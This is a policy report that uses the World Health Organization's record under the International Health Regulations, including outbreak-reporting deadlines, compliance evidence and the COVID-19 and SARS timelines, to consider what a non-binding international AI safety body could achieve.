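# What the World Health Organization's record suggests a soft-law body could achieve for AI safety

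## What is a soft-law body, and what powers does WHO have?

Soft law means international commitments that do not legally bind states, such as declarations, codes of conduct and recommendations. A soft-law body is an international organisation that can advise governments, publish information and convene meetings, but cannot penalise a state that ignores it. Many proposals for an international AI safety body would give it only those powers. Calls for an international AI safety body have continued, including one from political leaders in September 2026.

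The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, has worked much like a soft-law body since 1948. Its members can write binding rules on the spread of disease, and nearly every government has accepted them. But WHO cannot fine a government or send inspectors into a country that refuses them. Its dealings with states over outbreaks, emergency advice and tobacco therefore show how governments respond when an international body can ask but not compel.

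### Binding rules without enforcement

A rule binds a state when the state has accepted a legal duty to follow it. Breaking the rule is then a wrong under international law, and a state harmed by the breach may respond with a countermeasure, which means it stops performing a duty it owes to the state that broke the rule. A nonbinding instrument, such as a declaration, creates no legal duty, so a government that disregards it may harm its reputation but does not give other governments a legal claim against it.

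International law has no central enforcer, so a treaty can fully bind its parties even when nobody has the power to check on them or penalise a breach. *Implementation and Compliance in International Law* (Burci, Chabert and colleagues, 2023) describes other reasons states comply. A state that breaks its word may find fewer partners for later agreements. Other states may stop meeting their own obligations in return, or retaliate in some other way. Governments may also be persuaded to accept rules, or copy the governments around them. Reciprocity probably does little to secure compliance in public health, since a country gains nothing by hiding its own outbreak because its neighbour hid one. Reputation and persuasion can also lead states to keep nonbinding promises, so an agreement's legal form does not by itself determine how states will behave under it.

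Some treaty bodies have strong inspection powers. Under the chemical weapons treaty, one party can request a "challenge inspection" of another, and the inspectors do not need the second party's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely inspects nuclear sites. In global health, as Burci and colleagues point out, on-site verification needs the state's explicit consent. WHO's outbreak rules are legally binding, like the chemical weapons treaty, but they give WHO no right to inspect without that consent.

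### Three ways to make a rule

WHO's lawmaking body is the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all its member states. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the Assembly three instruments, which differ mainly in what a government must do before a text binds it.

Under Article 19, the Assembly can adopt a convention or agreement on any matter within WHO's competence by a two-thirds vote. It binds only the members that accept it through their own constitutional procedures, which often means a vote in parliament. Article 20 requires each member to act on the question of acceptance within eighteen months and, if it does not accept in that time, to give its reasons. The Assembly used Article 19 to adopt the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) in 2003 and the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries,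 explains that the Pandemic Agreement cannot enter into force until states ratify it.

Articles 21 and 22 reverse the default. The Assembly can adopt regulations on five subjects:

- quarantine and other procedures against the international spread of disease
- the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices
- standards for diagnostic procedures
- standards for the safety, purity and potency of medicines and similar products in international trade
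- the advertising and labelling of those products

A regulation binds every member after due notice, except those that notify WHO's Director-General of a rejection or reservation before a deadline. A government that does nothing is therefore bound. The main example is the International Health Regulations (IHR), the rules on reporting and responding to health threats that cross borders.

This opt-out power is unusual in international law, and its drafters gave it to WHO so that rules could be updated quickly. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, trace the reasoning to a WHO text that accompanied the first regulations in 1951. According to that text, medicine and transport were changing too fast for the older system, with "its cumbrous procedure of special international conferences and ratifications". Designers of a body for AI face the same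 problem.

Article 23, the third route, lets the Assembly make non-binding recommendations on any matter within WHO's competence. In 1981 the Assembly adopted one such recommendation, the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes, to restrain the promotion of infant formula.

WHO's Constitution does provide for one penalty. Under Article 7, the Assembly can suspend a member's voting privileges and services if the member fails to pay its dues "or in other exceptional circumstances". The IHR do not link this penalty to breaches of the regulations. Suspending services would also be an odd way to punish a country for hiding an outbreak, because it would cut the country off from WHO's help when other countries most needed WHO to be there.

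### What the International Health Regulations require

The Assembly adopted the first version of the International Health Regulations in 1951, as the International Sanitary Regulations, to cover six diseases. By 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list. WHO could act only on information from governments, which often supplied none. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, list failure to generate compliance among the old rules' defects. WHO began revising the rules in 1995, but it took the epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2002 and 2003 to get the revision finished. The Assembly adopted the new text in 2005, and it came into force in June 2007.

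The 2005 text replaces the short list of diseases with a test that officials can apply to any event, whatever its cause. States must report even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza to WHO without applying the test. For everything else, officials ask four questions: whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. Baker and Fidler recount that British investigators tried a draft of the test on the 30 events reported in the surveillance bulletin for England and Wales during 2003. It flagged 12, including every event the investigators considered a potential international emergency.

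The official term for such an emergency is a "public health emergency of international concern", or an international health emergency for short. The duty to notify covers events that may become one, so a state cannot wait until it is certain. Several deadlines then apply.

| Duty | Who must act | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a report of an urgent event | National authorities | 48 hours |
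| Notify WHO of an event that may be an international health emergency | The state where it occurs | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Give a first reply when WHO asks about an event it has heard of elsewhere (a verification request) | The state where the event is said to be occurring | 24 hours |
| Tell WHO of a risk abroad that shows up in imported or exported cases, carriers of infection or goods | Any state with evidence of it | 24 hours after receiving the evidence, as far as practicable |
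| Report measures that significantly disrupt travel or trade and that WHO has not recommended | The state imposing them | 48 hours after they begin |

The deadlines in the first two rows together allow a state three days, counted from when a report reaches the national level. Local clinics and provincial offices must report "immediately", with no fixed deadline, and Baker and Fidler expected most of the delay to occur at those levels. A state can therefore meet both deadlines and still tell WHO about an outbreak weeks after the first patient fell ill.

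To make prompt reporting possible, the IHR also require each state to keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and to build "core capacities", meaning the staff, laboratories and reporting lines needed to detect and handle an outbreak. States had until June 2012 to do this and could get extensions to 2016. WHO must help when a state asks, but the IHR set aside no WHO money for this.

WHO has duties and powers of its own. It can gather reports from anyone, including journalists, doctors and other organisations, which the pre-2005 rules did not allow, but it must ask the government concerned to confirm or deny them before acting. It confidentially gives other states the information they need to protect themselves, and has a limited power to do so when the affected state will not cooperate. The Director-General decides whether an event is an international health emergency. The affected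 state has a right to put its case, but if the two sides cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General decides after taking the advice of an expert committee. By declaring an emergency, WHO tells every other government that the problem is now theirs as well, which is a considerable power for a body that cannot punish.

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as border screening. The IHR define these as "non-binding advice" that lapses after three months unless renewed. States may go further than WHO advises if they can justify it scientifically, and WHO may ask a state to reconsider if it finds the justification weak. Two states in dispute over the rules must try to negotiate or mediate a settlement, but arbitration is compulsory only for states that have agreed to it. A dispute between WHO and a state goes to the World Health Assembly,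 where the state has a vote. The regulations are therefore weakest during a crisis, when governments are deciding whether to follow WHO's advice.

### What the 2024 amendments added

The COVID-19 pandemic led to the largest revision of the International Health Regulations since 2005. The United States started the process (Burci 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*), and governments proposed more than 300 changes. The Assembly adopted a much smaller package on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

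Each state must now name a national authority to coordinate the rules at home, whereas before it needed only a contact office. The Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the ordinary international health emergency, for communicable diseases that are spreading widely, or are at high risk of doing so, and that threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies or economies. A new States Parties Committee, open to all states party to the rules, will discuss how well the rules are working, and a financial mechanism will help poorer countries find money for core capacities. Phelan and Gostin note that the duty to notify stayed the same apart from small changes, such as an instruction to run the four-question test on clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause.

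None of this introduced a penalty. The text describes the committee as "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and requires it to work in a "non-punitive" manner. Phelan and Gostin call it the first compliance mechanism in the history of the IHR, but they read its mandate as helping states carry out the rules, not judging whether they have. Governments deliberately kept it weak because they were concerned about sovereignty and were negotiating the Pandemic Agreement at the same time. The committee's first meeting was due in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2026. In *WHO*, a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) objected that the committee's draft terms of reference could compromise the states' own oversight. Governments would not accept a committee with power to find fault even after a pandemic that killed millions, so an AI body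 should not count on getting one at its founding.

The amendments were also the hardest test of the opt-out route. Eleven states rejected them. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve new international obligations first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections once that is done. The others included the United States, whose delegate had spoken in favour on the day of adoption. According to the South Centre, the states that refused did so mainly to assert national sovereignty over health security. An opt-out rule brings in governments that are indifferent or slow to act, but it does not keep in a government that has decided to leave.

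### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

To judge whether the IHR work, we need to distinguish compliance, implementation and effectiveness, which people often use interchangeably. Compliance means that a state follows a rule or recommendation. Implementation means that it has set up the laws, offices and budgets that a commitment requires. Effectiveness means that the commitment has changed behaviour or outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it.

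An imaginary country used to report outbreaks to WHO forty days after its health ministry assessed them. It accepts the IHR, passes a law and opens a reporting office with staff on call at night. At the next outbreak, it notifies WHO ten days after the assessment. It has implemented the rules but not complied with them, since the limit is 24 hours. The rules have still been effective if they caused the thirty-day improvement. A neighbour that has always reported the next day complies perfectly, but the rules have changed nothing there. Burci and colleagues make the same point in general terms, writing that an instrument that merely records existing behaviour will show high compliance and low effectiveness.

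Most of the evidence on international rules concerns compliance, and scholars have long disagreed over how to read it. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, gives the optimistic reading. It argues that states generally intend to keep their agreements, because they negotiated the terms, the terms usually suit them, and following an established rule takes a bureaucracy less effort than deciding each time whether to break it. When states do fall short, the usual causes are an ambiguous text, a lack of money or skill, or the years it takes to change behaviour within a country. On this view, sanctions are mostly unnecessary, and an international body does better to clarify the rules, make states' performance visible and help those that are struggling, all of which a soft-law body can do.

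George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is often high and enforcement rare, but denied that this shows enforcement is unnecessary, because governments may be complying with agreements that require little of them. They proposed measuring an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating while others comply, and the heavier the penalty needed to deter it. If that is right, a body without penalties can look successful for decades while its agreements are shallow, then fail the first time it needs a deep one.

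A high rate of compliance fits both accounts, so the useful cases are failures to comply, especially where the rule is clear and the state is plainly able to follow it. The IHR's reporting deadlines come close to meeting both conditions. The 24-hour limit is clear, and once officials have finished their assessment, notifying WHO takes a rich country almost no staff or equipment, though it may then lose trade and tourism. A late report from a wealthy government with good laboratories therefore suggests unwillingness, while one from a government with few laboratories could reflect either unwillingness or inability. Baker and Fidler expected both problems before the 2005 rules came into force.

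Downs and his co-authors also raise the problem now usually called the selection effect. States choose which agreements to join, and those that join would often have acted the same way without the agreement. A government already planning to ban cigarette advertising, for example, has little reason to stay out of the tobacco treaty. If the treaty's members later have stricter laws than non-members, the treaty may have caused the difference, or it may only have attracted governments that were going to pass such laws anyway.

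The IHR have much less of this problem. No WHO member opted out of the 2005 text, and Phelan and Gostin count 196 parties, so the group includes governments that had little wish to report anything. Their behaviour is better evidence of how such rules affect unwilling states than the behaviour of volunteers could be. But with almost no states outside the IHR, researchers have no comparison group, and have to compare reporting before and after the rules changed, or one kind of state with another. Near-universal membership may also have kept the rules modest. Burci and colleagues describe a "compliance trilemma", in which an agreement can usually have only two of wide participation, ambitious commitments and high compliance, and the IHR were clearly designed for wide participation.

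In January 2025, the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO on 22 January 2026. Phelan and Gostin point out that the IHR contain no procedure for a former WHO member to stop being a party, and they think the United States most closely fits the category of a non-member state still bound by the rules. States that rejected the 2024 amendments are still bound by the unamended IHR, including the requirement to notify WHO within 24 hours.

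## Do states report outbreaks on time?

States often report late. In 2025, governments met the IHR's 24-hour deadline for answering WHO's requests to verify an outbreak only 61% of the time. But in a typical outbreak, most of the delay comes before any deadline starts, while the national health ministry does not yet know about it.

### Which delay the 24-hour rule covers

Reporting an outbreak involves several steps. People fall ill, and discovery comes later, when a doctor, laboratory or journalist notices something unusual. Local officials pass the report to the national authorities, who assess it using the four questions in the IHR. If the event qualifies, the state notifies WHO. A laboratory confirms the cause either before or after the notification. At some point the government, the press or WHO tells the public.

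The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts only once a state has assessed the event. The amended text, published by the Council of the EU, keeps that starting point.

Suppose the first patient in an outbreak falls ill on 1 March. Doctors mistake the cases for ordinary pneumonia until 24 March, and the health ministry hears of them the next day. It finishes its assessment on 27 March and notifies WHO on 28 March. The state has met every deadline, yet WHO learns of the outbreak 27 days after it began.

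Real delays have been much longer. In Saudi Arabia, about three months passed between the first known patient with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) seeking care and the first public announcement, because nobody had a definitive laboratory diagnosis. In Guinea, doctors did not at first recognise the Ebola outbreak announced in 2014, and the virus had several months to spread towards the capital. No deadline for notifying WHO could have helped in those months, because the government had not yet identified an outbreak to report.

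### How long it takes for the public to hear

Chan and colleagues (2010) estimated these delays for outbreaks worldwide between 1996 and 2009. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) repeated the method in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* and extended the period by five years.

Both teams started from Disease Outbreak News, WHO's public bulletins on outbreaks. They left out seasonal and permanently present diseases, single cases, food poisoning, laboratory accidents and outbreaks confined to animals. For each remaining outbreak they searched three unofficial warning systems: ProMED, a reporting network moderated by experts; the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian government service that scans the news; and HealthMap, a largely automated service that collects reports online. They dated the start of an outbreak to the first known symptoms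 or medical visit, its discovery to the earliest sign that somebody had recognised it, such as an alert or a laboratory result, and its public communication to the earliest public report or announcement.

Kluberg and colleagues found usable start dates for 347 outbreaks. Each 95% confidence interval in the table is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Milestone | Median days from the start of the outbreak | 95% confidence interval |
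|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 20 | 16 to 25 |
| First public communication | 32 | 29 to 38 |
| Laboratory confirmation | 36 | 32 to 46 |
| WHO's own report | 49 | 44 to 55 |

The table has no row for notification. Both teams used a notification to WHO only as one of several possible signs of discovery, so their results do not show how many states met the 24-hour limit. They do show that the median outbreak went unnoticed for almost three weeks, far longer than the three days the IHR give a national government to assess and report an event.

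WHO was also slow to publish, typically reporting an outbreak more than two weeks after the public first heard of it. Kluberg and colleagues explain that WHO generally waited for laboratory confirmation and the national authorities' consent. A third of first public communications were WHO reports, so in those cases the public heard nothing until WHO published.

Delays differed widely between regions. In Africa, the median was 27 days to discovery and 43 to public communication, compared with 13 and 15 days in South-East Asia. The Western Pacific, which includes China, had the fastest discovery, at a median of 5 days, but its median for public communication was 19 days. Europe's medians were 20 and 31 days, surprisingly slow for a rich region, although they are based on only 25 outbreaks.

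A similar pattern appears when Kluberg and colleagues sort outbreaks by how democratic the country was at the time. In the most democratic quarter, the median was 17 days to discovery and 23 to public communication. In the least democratic quarter, the medians were 10 and 32.5 days, so officials there appear to have found outbreaks sooner but announced them later. This is only a hint that some governments knew about outbreaks and kept quiet, because the confidence intervals overlap and Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend over time across these groups.

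These medians could be too low or too high. The sample includes only outbreaks that WHO eventually wrote about, so it misses any that a government hid permanently. But Kluberg and colleagues think their method of estimating missing dates made delays look somewhat longer than they were.

### Notification in Africa

The best evidence on notification itself comes from WHO's African Region, which has 47 member states. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. Six of its ten authors worked for WHO's regional office. The study used the office's event database, which records when national authorities learned of each outbreak (detection) and when the state first told WHO (notification).

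| Year the outbreak began | Median days from first case to detection | Median days from detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

Detection became much faster, but notification became slower. Both trends held after Impouma and colleagues adjusted for the type of disease, national income, health spending and several other factors.

The median of four days in 2019 is longer than the three days the IHR allow from the moment a report reaches the national authorities. This does not show that most states broke the rules that year, because some of these outbreaks, such as local measles, may not have met the test for notification. But reporting was getting slower while WHO was giving the region more help. It had set up its Health Emergencies Programme in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, partly to strengthen surveillance in member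 states.

One innocent explanation is that early detection makes notification harder. A ministry that hears of an outbreak after four days has fewer cases and less laboratory evidence to go on than one that hears after fourteen, so it may need longer to decide whether the event is serious. If so, WHO would still learn of outbreaks sooner overall, and judging by the medians, it did.

Detection may have improved less than it appears. Impouma and colleagues had the dates they needed for 73% of the outbreaks that began in 2017 but only 54% of those that began in 2019. The data also exclude outbreaks that began late in 2019 and went unnoticed until 2020, so detection in 2019 probably looks faster than it was.

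### How quickly states answer WHO

The share of verification requests that states answer on time is the clearest available measure of compliance with an IHR deadline. To answer on time, a state only has to acknowledge the request and pass on whatever information it already has, even if it is still investigating. The deadline runs from the date of WHO's request, so a government cannot postpone it by taking longer over its assessment.

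The newest global figure comes from WHO's report to the 2026 World Health Assembly. WHO sent 255 verification requests in 2025 and received answers to 61% of them within 24 hours, according to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network. States answered the remaining requests, about 100, late or not at all.

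A joint report by three WHO regional offices (WHO, 2022) gives response times for 2020 in the Americas and Europe. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas, covers that region from July 2023 to July 2024 in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024).

| Place and period | Requests | Answers within 24 hours | Later answers | No answer |
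|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas, 2020 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 12 | 4 |
| Europe, 2020 | 17 | 15 (88%) | 2 | 0 |
| Americas, July 2023 to July 2024 | 35 | No figure | No figure (31 answers in all) | 4 |
| World, 2025 | 255 | 61% | No figure | No figure |

The 62% for the Americas in 2020 was the region's best result on record, and WHO thinks the urgency of COVID-19 probably helped. The regional office for Africa had too little data on its requests to calculate a rate.

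States do much better in drills. In December 2024, PAHO sent a test message to all 35 states in the Americas. Within an hour, 24 had replied by email, and 32 had replied within 24 hours. So nearly every government in the region has an office that reads its messages and can respond within a day. A real request is harder because the office may have to get facts from a distant province or permission from a minister.

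How often governments are the first to tell WHO about an event is another sign of how willingly states report. Between 2007 and 2020, national governments were the first source for an average of 43% of the confirmed events that WHO recorded each year. WHO learned of the rest from its own staff, the media or other organisations. The true share from governments is probably higher, because WHO's country offices in Africa pass on information from governments and the database may credit the office. In the Americas, PAHO reports that national authorities were the first source for 79% of events in the year to July 2024.

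States more often report late than not at all. WHO logged 7,321 events worldwide between 2001 and 2020 and classed 341 of them, or about 5%, as unverifiable, meaning the responsible authorities never supplied the information needed to confirm or dismiss them.

### What WHO does not publish

WHO acknowledges late reporting but does not publish measurements of it. *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), an annual WHO report to the Assembly, notes in one sentence that delays in notification and verification continued in 2023. It does not state how many reports were late, how long the delays were or which countries were involved.

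The 2026 report included the 61%, but according to Ramakrishnan it left out what happened to the other requests and why states were late. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for the same information in a statement to the Assembly that year. WHO's annual figures also don't show how often states notify within 24 hours of completing an assessment, which is the most basic measure of compliance. To calculate this, WHO would need to know when each assessment ended, and usually only the government knows that.

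Some of the missing information would be easy to release. The Pan American Health Organization already publishes a table showing how many requests each state in the Americas received and how many it answered. In the year to July 2024, Venezuela answered none of its three requests and Cuba answered two of its three, while the other thirteen states that received requests answered them all. A global version that included response times would put governments' reputations at stake without requiring any new power to punish them.

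### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021 Thomas Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and several colleagues proposed a broader target called "7-1-7". Under it, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete a set of early response actions within the next seven days. These include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public.

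The 7-1-7 target differs from the IHR mainly in that it counts time from the start of the outbreak. A country that takes three weeks to notice an epidemic misses the target even if it tells WHO an hour later. The target is also voluntary, and its one-day step is for telling the authorities who must act, usually domestic ones rather than WHO.

Bochner and colleagues (2023) tested the target on 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries detected 54% of the events within seven days, notified the authorities of 71% within one day and completed the early response to 49% within seven days. They met all three parts of the target for 27%. They met the notification part most often, which fits the evidence from Kluberg and colleagues that much of the delay comes before notification. But these five countries had agreed to examine their own performance, so others may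 well do worse.

Few governments in the Americas had tried the method by mid-2024. PAHO's list of voluntary reviews includes an early action review, the exercise based on 7-1-7, for only one of its 35 member states, Costa Rica.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The outbreak in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019 was the most important test of the reporting rules so far.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2019 | The first of the 41 patients whom China initially confirmed falls ill. Researchers have since disputed this date. |
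| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notice leaks, and ProMED publishes a warning. |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases. WHO's office in China finds the announcement on the commission's website, and WHO's monitoring system picks up the ProMED warning. |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO sends China a verification request. |
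| 3 January | Chinese officials reply with information on 44 cases. |
| 5 January | WHO publishes its first Disease Outbreak News bulletin on the cluster. |
| 11–12 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome, and China shares it with WHO. |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China. |
| 20 January | Chinese officials announce that the virus spreads between people. |
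| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and is divided. The Director-General does not declare an international health emergency. |
| 30 January | The Director-General declares one. |
| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic. |

On 31 December 2019, WHO found a city government's public announcement of the COVID-19 outbreak. China's national authorities first gave WHO information two days after WHO requested it, missing the 24-hour deadline by about a day. WHO's regional offices later wrote that COVID-19 was "first reported to WHO on 31 December 2019", which can be misread as meaning that China notified WHO that day.

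The early warning on COVID-19 was quick by the standards of earlier outbreaks. Counting from 8 December, the public heard after 23 days and WHO published after 28, compared with medians of 32 and 49 days in the sample of Kluberg and colleagues. During the SARS epidemic, more than two months passed between the first cases in China and the first reports. The faster warning on COVID-19 still did not stop a pandemic, partly because a respiratory virus can travel a long way in three weeks.

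Every measure of timeliness discussed so far records when a government first said something, but not how much it said. Under the IHR, a state must keep sending WHO accurate and detailed information after its first report. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that government laboratories in China had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before its release. China did not announce that the virus spreads between people until 17 days after its first reply to WHO. A table of reporting delays would show COVID-19 as a verification request that China answered one day late, although the information that other governments most needed took much longer to arrive.

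### Did the legal duty make reporting faster?

Kluberg and colleagues compared how quickly outbreaks were discovered before and after 15 June 2007, when the new IHR took effect. They expressed the result as a hazard ratio, which here is the share of undiscovered outbreaks that came to light each day after that date, divided by the same daily share before it. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and a ratio of 2 would mean that the daily rate of discovery had doubled.

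The hazard ratio for discovery was 1.84, with a confidence interval of 1.44 to 2.35, which means the rate of discovery was 84% higher. Kluberg and colleagues describe this as an 84% reduction in delay, but the two are not the same. If the rate stays constant from day to day, a typical delay of 20 days would shrink to about 11, a reduction of 46%, whereas an 84% reduction would shorten it to about three.

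For public communication, the ratio was 1.18, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.49. That range includes anything from a 7% lower rate to a 49% higher one, so it is unclear from the data whether communication became faster.

The faster discovery of outbreaks after 2007 is weak evidence that the new rules worked. Detection was improving throughout the period as internet access and automated news scanning spread, and with a steady trend, later years will look better than earlier ones whatever cutoff date is chosen. Kluberg and colleagues checked for this by trying other cutoff dates. The largest difference came at June 2005, with a ratio of 2.01, two years before states had to follow the new rules.

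That result does not rule out an effect. The World Health Assembly adopted the new text in 2005, and some governments may have started preparing at once. The confidence intervals for 2005 and 2007 also overlap heavily, so the data don't show exactly when the change happened. But SARS had alarmed governments in 2003, and they might have invested in surveillance even without the new text.

Progress also slowed once the legal duty applied, whereas one might expect it to speed up if the duty had been the main cause. Chan and colleagues, whose data ended in 2009, estimated that discovery was improving by 7.3% a year and public communication by 6.2%. Kluberg and colleagues included the years to 2014 and put the averages at 5.5% and 2.5%. They point out that there is less room for improvement once delays have fallen. This is a fair explanation for discovery but a weaker one for public communication,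 where the median delay was still 32 days.

The worst delays became rarer. In the sample, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year took more than 102 days to discover before the new rules, and none did after 2007. Delays of more than 117 days in public communication fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75. This may be the most useful improvement, because an outbreak that goes unnoticed for months has the most time to spread. The IHR could have contributed, since they require states to build surveillance systems and allow WHO to act on unofficial reports, but the growth of online news would have had the same effect.

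The timing of public communication is also an imperfect test of the duty to notify, because states notify WHO confidentially and could have started doing so sooner without telling the public any sooner. The new rules may also have brought to light outbreaks that governments would once have hidden. Those outbreaks would enter the data with long delays and make the period after 2007 look worse than it was.

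Because there are almost no non-members to compare with members, researchers could compare diseases instead. Cholera, plague and yellow fever, the only three diseases the old rules still covered, account for 142 of the 347 outbreaks in the sample. If a legal duty speeds up reporting, delays should have fallen more for the diseases that the new rules added than for those three. Kluberg and colleagues had too few outbreaks each year to divide them by type of disease. WHO's event database, with more than 7,000 entries since 2001, might be large enough, but only WHO's professional staff can access it.

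## Why do states delay, and what makes them report sooner?

Some governments report an outbreak late because they lack the staff or laboratories to report it sooner. Others know enough to report but fear how the rest of the world will react. There is evidence for both explanations, so better laboratories will not fix every delay. Governments that would rather stay silent seem more likely to report when they expect the news to come out anyway.

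States have reason to fear losing trade and tourism if they report an outbreak. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work.

### Capacity and will

Catherine Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) tested whether a lack of capacity explains all late reporting, using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. If it did, countries with equally good surveillance would report equally quickly, however much trade they had to lose. Nobody can directly observe a government's unwillingness to report, so Worsnop used two conditions that should give a government more to lose by reporting: vulnerability to trade and travel barriers, and political opposition at home.

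Countries with more of either tended to report later, even after Worsnop accounted for their capacity to detect an outbreak, according to a summary in *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Katz and colleagues, 2024). The paper also describes two studies of the national offices that report to WHO. Officials there named poor surveillance as a major barrier at every level, but they also named fear of damage to tourism and trade.

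Worsnop's result is a correlation, and it depends on how well the study measured capacity. Countries that rely heavily on trade may differ from others in other ways that slow reporting. But the data miss outbreaks that governments permanently hid, which probably makes unwillingness to report look less important than it is.

A state's ability to detect outbreaks and its willingness to report them also affect each other. A government that does not intend to report outbreaks has less reason to pay for laboratories that would find them, so weak surveillance can be partly a choice.

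Some delays fit neither explanation well. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* covers 12,166 bird flu outbreaks that European countries reported between 2006 and 2023. Countries reported 74% of them within a week of the suspected start, but 10% took longer than 45 days. The delays differed greatly between countries and varied with the day of the week. Admitting to bird flu is expensive, but the fear of a trade ban doesn't change from one weekday to the next, so office routine must account for some of the delay.

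### What local officials say about delays

Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 health officials about what delays outbreak reports and interviewed 16 of them. The officials, many of them in local and provincial offices, were trainees or graduates of field epidemiology programmes, which teach outbreak investigation.

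| Barrier | High impact | At least some impact |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | 28 (50%) | 46 (82%) |
| Too few surveillance resources | 27 (48%) | 49 (88%) |
| Too few laboratory resources | 27 (48%) | 46 (82%) |
| Fear of punishment or blame | 24 (43%) | 43 (77%) |
| Fear of media exposure | 23 (41%) | 47 (84%) |
| Pressure not to report | 22 (39%) | 39 (70%) |
| Fear of economic damage | 20 (36%) | 44 (79%) |

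Lack of staff was the barrier most often rated "high impact", but fear of the media comes slightly ahead if we count everyone who saw at least some impact. With 56 respondents, a gap of a few people means little, and the safest reading is that most respondents had met both kinds of barrier.

In the interviews, officials described local unwillingness to report outbreaks. One had investigated a cholera outbreak in a tourist town that did not want to declare it. Another described an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in which the province apparently refused to pass a hospital's report upwards because the head of the provincial hospital would have been in trouble. The same official said that when a disease seemed dangerous enough, doctors sometimes bypassed the formal system and contacted someone they knew in the ministry.

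A third official said their team would confirm an outbreak and respond to it first, then report it to WHO after a week or two, well past the 24-hour deadline. The team delayed because it thought controlling the outbreak mattered more than notifying WHO, not because it lacked resources or wanted to hide the outbreak.

When asked what would help, 40 of the 56 respondents said that training in what and how to report would have a high impact, and 40 said the same about surveillance resources. Only 11 said this about punishing people who fail to report, the lowest figure for any measure in the survey. The respondents would face the punishment themselves, so they are not neutral judges. But many also said that staff already keep quiet for fear of blame, and more penalties could make that worse.

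This survey is too small and too selective to measure how common each barrier is. Talwar and colleagues had planned for 335 respondents, but only 14 of the 27 programmes and networks they contacted passed the survey on. Three-quarters of respondents worked in lower-middle-income countries, where staff shortages are likely to be worse, and only one worked in China. Most of the few respondents in high-income countries thought economic fears had no impact.

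Governments have mostly worked on improving capacity. During negotiations over the 2024 amendments, the online magazine Think Global Health objected that the proposals would do little about the political and economic barriers between local and national authorities. International rules have more influence once a national government knows about an outbreak and must decide whether to disclose it.

### SARS and WHO's power to publish

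The SARS epidemic showed that WHO could hear of an outbreak and still need the government's permission to discuss it. The first known cases date from 16 November 2002, in southern China. On 27 November, the Canadian news-scanning service GPHIN warned WHO of a possible influenza outbreak there. WHO asked the Chinese government for more information, but the government dismissed the request, according to *Empowered by Information* (2025), a study of WHO by the political scientist Zoe Xincheng Ge.

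WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong media reported an epidemic of unusual pneumonia. The next day, China's health ministry reported 300 cases and 5 deaths, and the government stressed that the outbreak was under control. Later that month, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to international travellers. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, fifteen weeks after GPHIN's warning.

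China continued to limit what WHO could learn. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting* (2011) recounts that Chinese officials kept WHO teams out of Guangdong, the province where the outbreak began, until early April. WHO scientists therefore could not confirm for themselves until mid-April that a new coronavirus was the cause. SARS reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that the outbreak cost the world economy between $30 billion and $100 billion.

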